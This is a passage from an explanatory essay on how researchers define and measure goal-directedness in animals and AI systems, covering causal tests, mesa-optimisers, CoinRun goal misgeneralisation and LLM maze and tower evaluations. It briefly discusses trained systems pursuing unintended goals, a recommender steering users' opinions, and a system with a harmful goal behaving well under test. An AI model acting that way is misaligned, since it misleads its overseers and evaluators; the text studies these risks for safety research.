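| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the third row the cheese is still probably on the right, but the mouse should choose left, because the ice will probably carry it right. Once it knows about the changes, a mouse that wants cheese should follow this whole pattern, unlike one that just likes turning right. To make sure the mouse knows, the experimenter can keep each change in place over many trials and record the policy after the mouse has stopped learning. Moving the cheese once, in secret, would be a different intervention, and a failure to respond to it wouldn't show whether the mouse wants cheese.

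The experimenter can also test whether the mouse values being on the right for its own sake. Suppose cheese now arrives at random, regardless of where the mouse is. A mouse that wants cheese stops adjusting to the ice, while one that wants to be on the right keeps adjusting. MEG can't distinguish them, because it scores a step towards a goal at least as highly as the goal itself.

Kenton and colleagues add that the adaptation must stop if the decision no longer affects anything. This excludes systems that change for other reasons. For example, a wooden door swells in damp weather, so how far it moves when pushed depends on the climate. But it would swell just as much if nobody ever needed to get through it.

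Their example of a system that never adapts is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It couldn't stop the water any better, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They argue that the method in *Agents and Devices* could mistake the rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. The causal test also rules out the stone that MEG gave the highest possible score for staying put.

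The test even distinguishes two versions of the robot that always switches rooms. Suppose an engineer rewires the controls so that "switch" leaves the robot where it is and "stay" moves it next door. A robot that wants to be in a different room will learn to send "stay", while one that merely sends "switch" will keep sending it and never leave the room. MEG gives both versions the same score because they behave identically until the rewiring.

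### Thermostats and trained networks

An ordinary thermostat switches on a heater when a room gets cold. If someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, making the room colder. By this definition, the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the replacement, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

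Kenton and colleagues treat the training process as the agent in most reinforcement learning systems, and usually not the policy it produces. A finished policy generally doesn't change when its actions start to have different effects, but training in the altered environment would have produced a different policy. They consider this distinction an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

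This result is awkward for anyone worried about what a trained system will do after training stops. It also depends on what the modeller counts as an input to the policy. Kenton and colleagues are confident that people are agents, partly because we can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. A network with fixed weights might also change its plan after reading such a message. If the modeller counts the message as an input, the network's policy hasn't changed, because it always included a response to that message. But the same is true of a person if her policy is defined to cover everything anyone might tell her.

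The procedure's labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as what it values. If the modeller leaves out a decision, the procedure treats whatever that decision directly affects as a decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels are meaningful only relative to a choice of variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* objects that someone must also specify by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer. MEG measures the degree of goal-directedness, though its score depends on which situations the system encounters.

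Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure finds every agent and nothing else. The most demanding assumptions are that every agent chooses the best available policy in every situation, and that the experimenter can change each mechanism in any way. Another excludes agents that share a goal. If a robot assistant has exactly the same goal as its user, the procedure merges them into one agent.

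The method can correct mistakes even when nobody could run all the experiments. Suppose a website recommends articles to maximise predicted clicks. Its designers calculate the predictions from a model of the user, hoping that the system will have no reason to change the user's opinions. This doesn't work if they built the model from records of past clicks, because a change in how articles affect people's opinions would change the records, then the predictions, and finally the recommendations. The recommendations therefore adapt to their own influence on people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way.

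### Rationality relations and the return of the constant function

Kenton and colleagues assume that agents choose the best policy. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, make this assumption a separate part of the definition. They use a rationality relation, which specifies the policies that would count as rational in each context for a system with a given utility function. A context is a setting of all the other mechanisms, such as one row of the mouse's table. The relation they mainly use is best response:

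A policy π is rational in context c if no other policy has a higher expected utility in c.

A system is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility function, if its policy is rational in every context. If the utility function is for getting cheese, the rational choices in the four rows are right, left, left and right. A mouse that always goes right is rational in only two of those rows, so it is not an agent relative to that function. Someone who thinks real agents reason differently can use another rationality relation and keep the rest of the definition.

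The definition doesn't restrict the utility function, so the original problem returns. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that every variable is an agent relative to a constant function, and therefore that every variable is an agent if any utility function is allowed. They write that describing something as maximising a constant function makes no false predictions, but no substantive ones either.

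Their remedy is to define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two contexts. This excludes the rock, the twitching robot and the mouse that always turns right, but not the constant function, which values all outcomes equally. Under that function, anything the wooden door does is a best response. Since the door also behaves differently in damp and dry climates, it qualifies as a non-trivial agent with no preferences. Excluding it also requires either a ban on indifference or Kenton and colleagues' condition that the adaptation stops when the behaviour has no effects.

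Jørgensen and colleagues use the framework to ask when several agents together form another agent. In a common type of reinforcement learning, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses actions the critic rates highly. The critic's only goal is accurate prediction and the actor's is high ratings, so neither has reward as its goal. Kenton and colleagues had suggested also modelling the pair as a single agent whose goal is reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this simpler model gives the same results as the detailed one under corresponding interventions.

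They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and predicted the outcome by treating each country as an agent with its own utility function. They compared this with predicting that nothing would change. Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95% when countries used a voting scheme that charges people for the effect of their votes on others, and by about 89% when they took the median vote. It increased the error by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided. A country can therefore resemble an agent to a greater or lesser extent, which partly answers the complaint that causal definitions allow only a yes or no.

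### Goals inside the system

Some researchers require both the right pattern of adaptation and a goal inside the system that helps produce the behaviour.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives a definition of this kind, in which an optimiser is a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because people designed it to, but it doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, with an objective different from the one used to train it.

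Like Kenton and colleagues' definition, this one excludes the finished thermostat, because the thermostat doesn't search through anything, even if its designers searched through possible thermostats. It also correctly includes the brute-force chess planner, which is a clear example of search by an explicit objective but got a low score from Kosoy's first definition because its program is short.

Richard Ngo proposed a broader set of criteria in 2020, in *AGI safety from first principles*. He listed six traits and treated each as a matter of degree:

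- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
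- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

A system can have some of these traits without the others. A robot whose excellent model of the world isn't connected to its motors might plan, but it isn't coherent. A rat that stops pressing for spoiled food shows some consequentialism and flexibility, though perhaps very little planning. Kenton and colleagues say that Ngo's systems are agents in a much stronger sense than their own, and that each trait leaves room for interpretation.

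### Search without a goal, and goals without search

A system can search by an explicit objective without trying to achieve anything in the world. The agent that picks actions beginning with the letter A could search a list of its actions, scoring each by its first letter. A navigation app compares thousands of routes by travel time, so it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. If drivers started turning left whenever the app told them to turn right, it would still display the fastest route, even though this no longer got anyone home sooner. Its choice of route doesn't depend on what happens when it displays that route.

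Other systems adapt to consequences without searching. A mouse with no model of the room might simply repeat whatever has recently earned it cheese. When the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, this mouse keeps going right for a while, finds nothing, and gradually switches. It passes Kenton and colleagues' test because the experimenter waits for it to finish learning before recording its policy. But it would fail an outcome devaluation test, in which the animal has to adjust before it experiences the new result of its action, so psychologists would call its behaviour a habit.

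So the two causal tests can disagree, depending on how much new experience the system gets. In Balleine and colleagues' experiment, the rats with an aversion performed the first action as often as the others when no sugar was available, but soon performed both actions less when the actions produced sugar again. For safety, the stricter test probably reveals more about what a system can do in unfamiliar conditions. A system that can work out the effects of a change in advance can get around an obstacle it has never met, whereas a trial-and-error learner has to fail first.

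The line between searching and not searching may also be blurred in neural networks. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a network that chooses strong chess moves without a separate search program. They found that it represents moves it is likely to make later in the game, and that disturbing these representations has an unusually large effect on its next move. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but not that it compares whole plans by an explicit objective.

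### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of two goals diverging in a trained AI system is a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. A utility function that rewards touching the coin and one that rewards reaching the end agreed on every training level, so no one could have told from any amount of training data which of them described the network better.

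Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in other places. The character usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. It had kept its skill in the new levels without pursuing the goal its designers intended. To distinguish this goal misgeneralisation from a network breaking down in new conditions, they used the comparison between agents and devices. They required that the behaviour in the new levels still look more like an agent's than a device's.

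The result of moving the coin is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the network wanted the coin. It doesn't show that the network wanted to reach the end of the level, because it might have been running to the right out of something like habit. To tell which, an experimenter would have to move the end of the level as well, and vary every other feature that accompanied success in training. Moving the coin during training also helps prevent the false goal. When the researchers did this in a small percentage of the training levels, the network learned to collect the coin much more reliably.

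In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked for the goal inside a network from the same project. This network guides a mouse through mazes, and in training the cheese was always towards the top right. In other mazes, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. The researchers identified eleven channels, or groups of internal values, that track where the cheese is. By editing these values, they could sometimes draw the mouse towards a place with no cheese. So the network's representation of the cheese helps to cause the mouse's movements, but it isn't the only cause. The researchers concluded that the network has several goals, and that the layout of the maze affects which one the mouse follows.

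## Goals need a richer form than a single utility function

We could still describe the maze network with a single utility function that values the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, but the function would be little more than a list of mazes. Some researchers doubt that adding constraints to utility functions is the right way to define a goal. They propose describing goals directly, without starting from a utility function.

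### Goals in a system's own concepts

Alongside his six traits, Ngo proposed that a system's goals are built from whatever concepts the system has. These concepts may refer to outcomes, such as a clean floor, to rules, such as "never lie", or to the system's own thinking, such as "decide impartially". Someone who wants to be cooperative usually cares about how she acts and decides as well as the results. On this view, the promise-keeper whom a ban on histories excluded has an ordinary goal.

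A utility function gives every outcome a number, however strange the outcome is, whereas a concept may not apply outside familiar situations. Suppose someone wants a coffee, and ordering ten would make it 1% more likely that at least one arrives. Someone maximising the probability of coffee would order ten, but most people order one. They may want to save money, but Ngo suggests that they may also never have thought of the goal as maximising that probability. A utility function that gives a little weight to saving effort and money would predict the same choice. The two accounts predict different choices only when extra coffees take no money or effort, and even then many people probably wouldn't order more.

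It is hard to say what a concept is in a trained network. Researchers found channels in the maze network that track the cheese, but Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese and is aware only of searching for something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing the mouse has met, its past behaviour can't show which concept it uses. An experimenter could put a yellow ball in the maze to test this, but many similar questions would remain. Two networks might also implement the same concept in completely different ways.

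Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks don't directly encode goals. That seems too strong. Sorting points into two groups is barely a goal, and the weights determine everything a network does, so any difference in behaviour must be in them somewhere. The experiment shows that simple classifiers are bad at finding that difference in raw weights. Someone could probably have identified the task by running each network on a few examples.

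Ngo doesn't define "concept" either. A reader asked him whether goals, as he describes them, were just utility functions that ignore any difference the system's concepts don't capture. He liked the idea but wasn't confident it would always fit, partly because some goals are rules.

### Programs, plans and groups of experiences

Other researchers have written structured goals down in full. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) criticise reducing every goal to a reward function. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. Whether today's space counts towards his goal depends on where he parked on all his earlier visits.

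Davidson and colleagues asked people to explore a simulated child's bedroom and invent a game for one player. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a program that takes a record of states and actions and returns a score. A simplified program for throwing a ball into a bin might look like this:

```
(then
   (once (agent_holds ball))
   (hold (in_motion ball))
   (once (in bin ball)))
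score: 1 point for each completed throw
```

A program for the goal of throwing a ball into a bin requires that the player hold the ball, that the ball then fly, and that it end up in the bin. Because the program has parts, a small change gives a related goal, such as throwing a block onto the desk. One participant's version also required the player to stay on the rug and not break anything on the desk. The researchers found 126 different structures. The five most common made up almost half of all the occurrences they counted, and half of the 126 appeared only once, so people seem to build new goals mostly from familiar parts.

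*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses PDDL, an existing planning language that describes the world as a set of facts. One goal in the paper is has(gem), which is equivalent to a reward function that is 1 when the fact is true and 0 otherwise. Unlike the indicator function for a policy, this goal doesn't specify how the agent gets the gem, so a planner can use it in any building that contains one.

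An observer can infer such a goal with Bayes' rule. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), the probability of a goal given some actions is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that someone with that goal would take those actions. The model assumes that agents usually choose actions that begin short plans. Suppose a red gem lies three steps to the left and a blue gem three steps to the right, and the observer considers them equally likely goals. For someone who wants the red gem, a step left begins a three-step plan and a step right begins a five-step plan. With the rationality parameter β set to 1, she steps left with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. After seeing one step left, the observer therefore considers red 88% likely, and after a second, 98% likely. The observer would conclude the same about a machine that always rolls left,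 because the two goals are the only explanations it considers.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, their word for histories. Distributions that the goal ranks equally form a telic state. In their example, six routes lead from someone's home to the park. If she only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If she also wants a coffee on the way, the routes that pass her café form one telic state and the rest form another.

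Here the goal determines which differences matter, so nobody has to provide a list of states first. Amir and colleagues also allow for agents that can't detect small differences, by treating two policies as equivalent if their chances of success are within some margin. But with a margin of 0.05, a 50% chance is equivalent to 54%, and 54% to 58%, while 50% is not equivalent to 58%. The groups of equivalent policies then overlap, so they no longer divide the policies into separate states.

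Telic states can express goals that no utility function over histories can. Suppose someone who is being followed wants to take each of two routes exactly half the time. The expected utility of tossing a coin is the average of the two routes' utilities, so it can't be higher than both. Telic states are based on a ranking of distributions over histories, which can put the coin toss above either route.

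### Preferences without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski criticises what he calls reductive utility, the view that a rational agent's utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. An agent that values beauty would then need a function that can identify beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

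The requirement to compute the number also excludes some preferences that seem reasonable. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pushing a button on any day, and −10 if it never pushes it. A program could search a complete history for the day of the push. But if the agent never pushes the button, the program searches forever, because no finite number of days without a push rules out a later one.

Demski prefers a framework developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which assigns probabilities and values directly to events. An event can be as vague as "we have a picnic", and there need not be any complete worlds underneath. If A and B can't both happen, their values must satisfy

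V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

For example, if a dry picnic is worth 8 and a wet one 0, and a dry picnic is three times as likely as a wet one, then a picnic is worth 6. The agent can later divide "dry picnic" into picnics with and without wasps, and it never has to reach a description that can't be divided further.

This agent can decide when to push the button. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pushing it, 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to pushing it on the second, and so on. The value of its situation is 0 at the start, −3.3 after one day without a push, −6 after two days and −7.8 after three. Each value can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. Since a push is worth 10 at any time, the agent pushes at once.

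A later review of the essay accepted the problem with quarks but found the solution incomplete, because the framework doesn't specify what language the events are in or how their values change with new evidence. The reviewer also changed the button example. Suppose the button is pushed on the day a randomly chosen computer program stops. No algorithm can compute the probability that the button is ever pushed, so working with events doesn't guarantee that an agent can compute the values it needs. Demski later explained that he had combined separate points about beliefs, utility and computability into one contrast for illustration.

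Ranking events doesn't necessarily mean giving up utility functions, either. In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) study rankings of events that are sets of complete states. They prove that if a ranking satisfies certain axioms, a probability and a utility can represent it, with each event ranked by its conditional expected utility. Demski can accept this, because his point is that the agent needn't be able to compute the underlying function.

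### Whether the richer forms exclude the twitching robot

Most of these forms still allow the original construction. A program that scores states and actions can contain a copy of the twitching robot's policy and add a point whenever the robot follows it. In Demski's framework, the event "the robot follows its policy" can be worth 1 and its opposite 0. Telic states make the problem worse, because a goal can rank the exact distribution of experiences that a coin-tossing robot produces above all others. Only policies that produce the same distribution satisfy that goal, whereas the indicator function for a random policy left ties with other policies.

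The goal has(gem) looks safer only because the planning language has terms for gems but none for the robot's past moves. If someone adds facts such as moved(left, step 3), the language can describe any finite series of moves. Keeping such facts out of the vocabulary is the same ban on rewarding actions, applied to the language in which goals are written.

Abel and Ho use a distinction from linguistics to separate the syntax of a goal, which is how someone writes it, from its semantics, which is the preference between policies that it expresses. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" have different syntax but nearly the same semantics. Potential-based shaping also changes the syntax of a goal without changing the best behaviour.

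Suppose only one route through a maze leads to the cheese. "Get the cheese" and "go left, left, then right" accept exactly the same behaviour, so semantics within that maze can't show that the second goal is trivial. Their syntax differs, but a rule against lists of moves would depend on the language, as description length did, because someone could invent a single word for the list. A rule for interpreting goals across many mazes distinguishes them, because if someone moves the cheese, the first goal requires a new route while the second still requires the same moves.

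Abel and Ho also emphasise that goals combine with other goals and with new knowledge. A runner who wants to finish a marathon without injury will increase her distance gradually, and if she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start stretching. Behaviours don't combine in the same way. If a rat can collect a blue cheese on one route to a big cheese and a pink cheese on another, averaging the routes may take it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones.

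This suggests testing whether learning about the world can change what a goal requires, although Abel and Ho don't offer these properties as a definition of a goal. The twitching robot fails if its goal is to do exactly what its policy prescribes, because nothing it learns can change what that goal requires. "Never lie" passes, because learning that a statement is false changes what the speaker may say. But the test is still too permissive, because the agent that picks actions beginning with A also passes, since learning that someone has renamed its actions would change what it should do.

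Davidson and colleagues have another way to sort programs, though they built it to generate new games. They trained a function to score people's games above randomly damaged copies, based on 89 features of each program. They searched for new programs with high scores and asked 100 people to judge the results. The judges gave generated games with the same broad features as a real one ratings statistically indistinguishable from those of real games. They rated generated games unlike any real one as less human-like and less fun to watch. Such a function would probably reject a program that copies a twitching robot. Like Broome's rule, it might also reject a goal that no person would have, such as making heaps with a prime number of stones.

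### Whether goals exist only for an observer

Each of these tests depends on someone's choice of vocabulary, mazes or examples. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this kind of dependence that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

One of their arguments is about how finely to describe a goal. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a wide margin, or to win within an hour. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to the description, and behaviour that fits one version often also fits others.

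Another argument concerns agents that respond to each other. If two mice compete for cheese and one moves away from it, the other must work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Its answer depends on what it thinks the first mouse expects it to do. The calculations soon become unmanageable, and models that avoid them leave out part of the explanation for the behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a goal has to exist inside the animal. They cite Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice learning a task encoded their progress through it. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that the mice could reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

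These are good reasons to think that goal-directedness is relative to a choice of variables, but a relative property can still be real. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. An observer can choose whether to measure against the train or the track, but that choice determines the speed. Similarly, the MEG score of the robot that always switches rooms depends on whether the observer records where it started, but anyone who uses the same variables will get the same score.

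The comparison is imperfect because physicists can convert one speed into the other, while there is no general formula for converting an MEG score between sets of variables. Still, some sets of variables are better than others regardless of the observer's taste. For example, the description "it wants to be in the other room" implies a prediction about what the robot will do if an engineer rewires its controls, and that prediction may be false. The tennis player's goal can also be tested, for example by giving her a choice between a safe shot that wins narrowly and a risky one that could win by more. If no possible situation would distinguish two versions of a goal, there may be no fact about which one she has, and the sceptics seem to be right about such cases.

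The difficulty of modelling two mice is a weaker reason for doubt, since a quantity can be real even if nobody can calculate it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a failed measurement may only show that the model is inadequate. They suggest running realistic simulations with many agents and watching for features such as persistence, without first attributing goals to the agents. But an observer can't record that a system persists without deciding what it persists in doing, so the observer still has to choose the variables.

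Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to goal measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. In a safety test, researchers would also need to name the variables in advance, because a developer who chose them afterwards could get a score of zero by leaving out the one that mattered.

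## Whether behaviour alone can show that a system has a goal

After researchers have agreed which variables to record and written them down before the test, they still have to decide whether watching the system's behaviour is enough or whether they also need to look inside it.

On a behavioural account, such as Dennett's intentional stance or MEG, a goal is a pattern in what a system does. On an internal account, two systems can behave alike and still have different goals. Suppose a chess program searches for winning moves, and an enormous table lists the move this program would make in every position. They play identically, so a behavioural account counts both as trying to win, but under Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, which is an internal account, only the program has that objective, because the table doesn't search.

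"Behaviour" can mean what a system has done so far or what it would do in every possible situation. A record of past behaviour can leave open a question that further behaviour would answer, as the CoinRun network's training record did. The chess program and its table are a harder case because they make the same move in every position.

There is also a practical reason to look inside a system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system with a harmful goal may behave well in a test because good behaviour serves that goal.

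### Recovering a model of the world from a policy

Behaviour can reveal a lot about what a system has learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who has the complete policy of a sufficiently capable agent can use it to work out how the agent's environment responds to actions.

The agent takes a goal as an input, along with the history so far, and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a room and then pressing a button, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

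Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that an observer extracts from the policy. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent goals that it can reach in either of two incompatible ways, and see which it chooses. For example, suppose a robot on an icy floor slips on a quarter of its steps. An observer tells it to press a red button and then slip at most r times in 100 steps, or else press a blue button and then slip more than r times. A capable robot presses the button that gives it the better chance of success. It presses blue when r is 10 and red when r is 40. By trying the values in between, the observer finds that the robot changes buttons at about 25, and can infer that the chance of slipping is about 25% without seeing the robot take a step.

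With a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the formula guarantees an estimate within 0.065 of the true probability of 0.25. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals the probability to within 0.02 if it does so for goals of depth 10,001. But Richens and colleagues show that when an agent only has to get the right result on its next step, even a perfect agent's policy puts no limits on what the transition probabilities could be.

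They also tested the method on agents that broke its assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, at every depth they tried. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem's guarantee.

Behaviour can therefore reveal something about what a system has learned. But the theorem concerns the agent's knowledge of the world and doesn't identify the agent's own aims. The observer supplies the goals and assumes that the agent pursues them competently. Richens and colleagues compare this with two older problems. Planning starts from a world model and a goal and finds a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a world model and finds a goal. Their method starts from a policy and a goal and finds a world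 model. Each method needs two of the three, and someone watching an unfamiliar AI system may have only one of them.

Richens and colleagues describe a version of the theorem in which the agent needs to do well only by its own model of the world, which may be false. The same procedure then recovers the agent's beliefs. Suppose the robot on the icy floor knows the floor perfectly but takes "slip" to mean "step without slipping". It will change buttons at about 75. An observer who takes the goals for granted will conclude that the robot believes it slips three times in four, when it has true beliefs and a different goal.

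Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. The procedure uses only the policy, so it would extract the same model from the chess table as from the program that searches.

### When past behaviour does not settle the next choice

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far an observer can predict an agent's choices after its environment changes. The paper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. The observer knows those effects and the agent's utility function, but may still be unable to predict what the agent will do after the change.

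Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, to make as many patients as possible healthy. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Two different world models agree about the original patients:

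| Patient type | Original blood pressure | Originally healthy with | With the second drug, world model 1 | With the second drug, world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |

In the original population, A works for two types in five and B for three, so the AI chooses B under either model. Once everyone takes the second drug, B works for 80% and A for 20% under world model 1, but A works for 80% and B for 40% under world model 2. An AI with the first model will then keep choosing B and an AI with the second will switch to A, even though both behaved identically before.

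Nobody has seen how patients of types 2, 3 and 5 respond when their blood pressure is good. Of the other two types, B works for both and A for one, which gives B an advantage of 0.2 across the whole population. The three types with unknown responses could change this by up to 0.6 in either direction. B's advantage in the AI's model is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

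With better coverage, the observer could predict the AI's choice. Suppose nine in ten patients already had good blood pressure, and B worked for all of them and A for a third. B's known advantage would be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the unknown tenth could change it by at most 0.1, so the AI would choose B whichever model it had. Observing an agent in more environments can narrow the range in the same way. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no past behaviour can rule out any decision.

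This assumes that the AI wants what the observer thinks it wants. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to pursue some substitute for health, such as its own idea of how a disease progresses. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to health, B's advantage could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and past behaviour again gives no guidance. If the observer instead knows that a healthy patient also counts as healthy under the substitute at least 90% of the time, the range narrows to between −0.64 and 0.82, which is only a little wider than when the AI is assumed to want health itself.

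These results are consistent with the world-model theorem. Someone who knows an agent's goals can often work out what it knows about the environment it has mastered, but may still be unable to predict how the agent will behave if that environment changes. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment.

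Bellot and colleagues' result supports the internal account less than it may seem to. World models 1 and 2 would produce different behaviour as soon as a patient on the second drug arrived, so a behavioural account can accept that they differ. The result shows that this difference can't be inferred from the old record. This is a problem for safety testing, because developers can't always wait to see how a system behaves in a new situation.

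### Comparing a model's effort with its ability

Language models add the difficulty that failure may come from a lack of either skill or effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by comparing a model's performance with the best its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its abilities − random performance)

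Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm. The experimenters have already tested how accurately the model can measure a block, and they calculate that a model with this accuracy would average 17 cm if it tried. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures less accurately and could average only 16 cm would score 1 for the same towers, because the score doesn't penalise a model for being unskilled.

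In the experiments, blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Models could take any number of measurements. Everitt and colleagues first gave the models single blocks to measure, then simulated what each model could build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. In other tasks, models had to build two towers as equal in height as possible, sometimes with interruptions and a 20% chance that the environment would replace the model's action with a random one.

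Most of the eight models tested didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. On the task with interruptions, both made mistakes but did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could carry out a given plan almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the others on the whole task.

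The order of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouragement fell far short of closing the gap. The scores are a poor guide to later systems, because all of these models date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length, which often made up the environment's replies.

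Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach might deal with the stone that craves cheese, because it compares the stone only with what a stone can do. A stone's best performance equals its random performance, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Giving a stone no score seems reasonable, and better than giving it the highest possible score.

But the measure covers only the goal that the experimenters put in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model that measures each block once may be pursuing either goal very well. Everitt and colleagues compare this with an animal that saves energy while looking for food. A low score therefore shows that something limits the model's pursuit of tall towers, but not whether that limit comes from another goal. Nor does a high score show that the model has the goal of building tall towers,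 since a model whose only goal was to please its examiners would also build them.

### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combined behavioural tests with an attempt to read the goal inside the model. It used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a whole maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time, in as few moves as possible.

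The system made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. But when the researchers reflected or rotated a maze, or swapped the start with the goal, its performance didn't change significantly. We would expect this if it was using the layout to reach the goal and not just favouring certain directions.

The researchers then added a key and a locked door. When the door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in 100% of runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In a third kind of maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in about 67% of runs, and it reached the goal less often than in the same maze without a key (71% against 76%).

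About 97% of the model's moves in the mazes without a door were optimal, and the figure of 75% covers only the rest. The attraction to the key still needs an explanation. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. The lengthy explanation of keys and doors in the instructions may also have contributed. Or the model may have a weak goal of collecting keys. Its moves fit all of these explanations. An experimenter could try a version of outcome devaluation by telling the model that picking up the key ends the game in failure, then checking whether it avoids the key.

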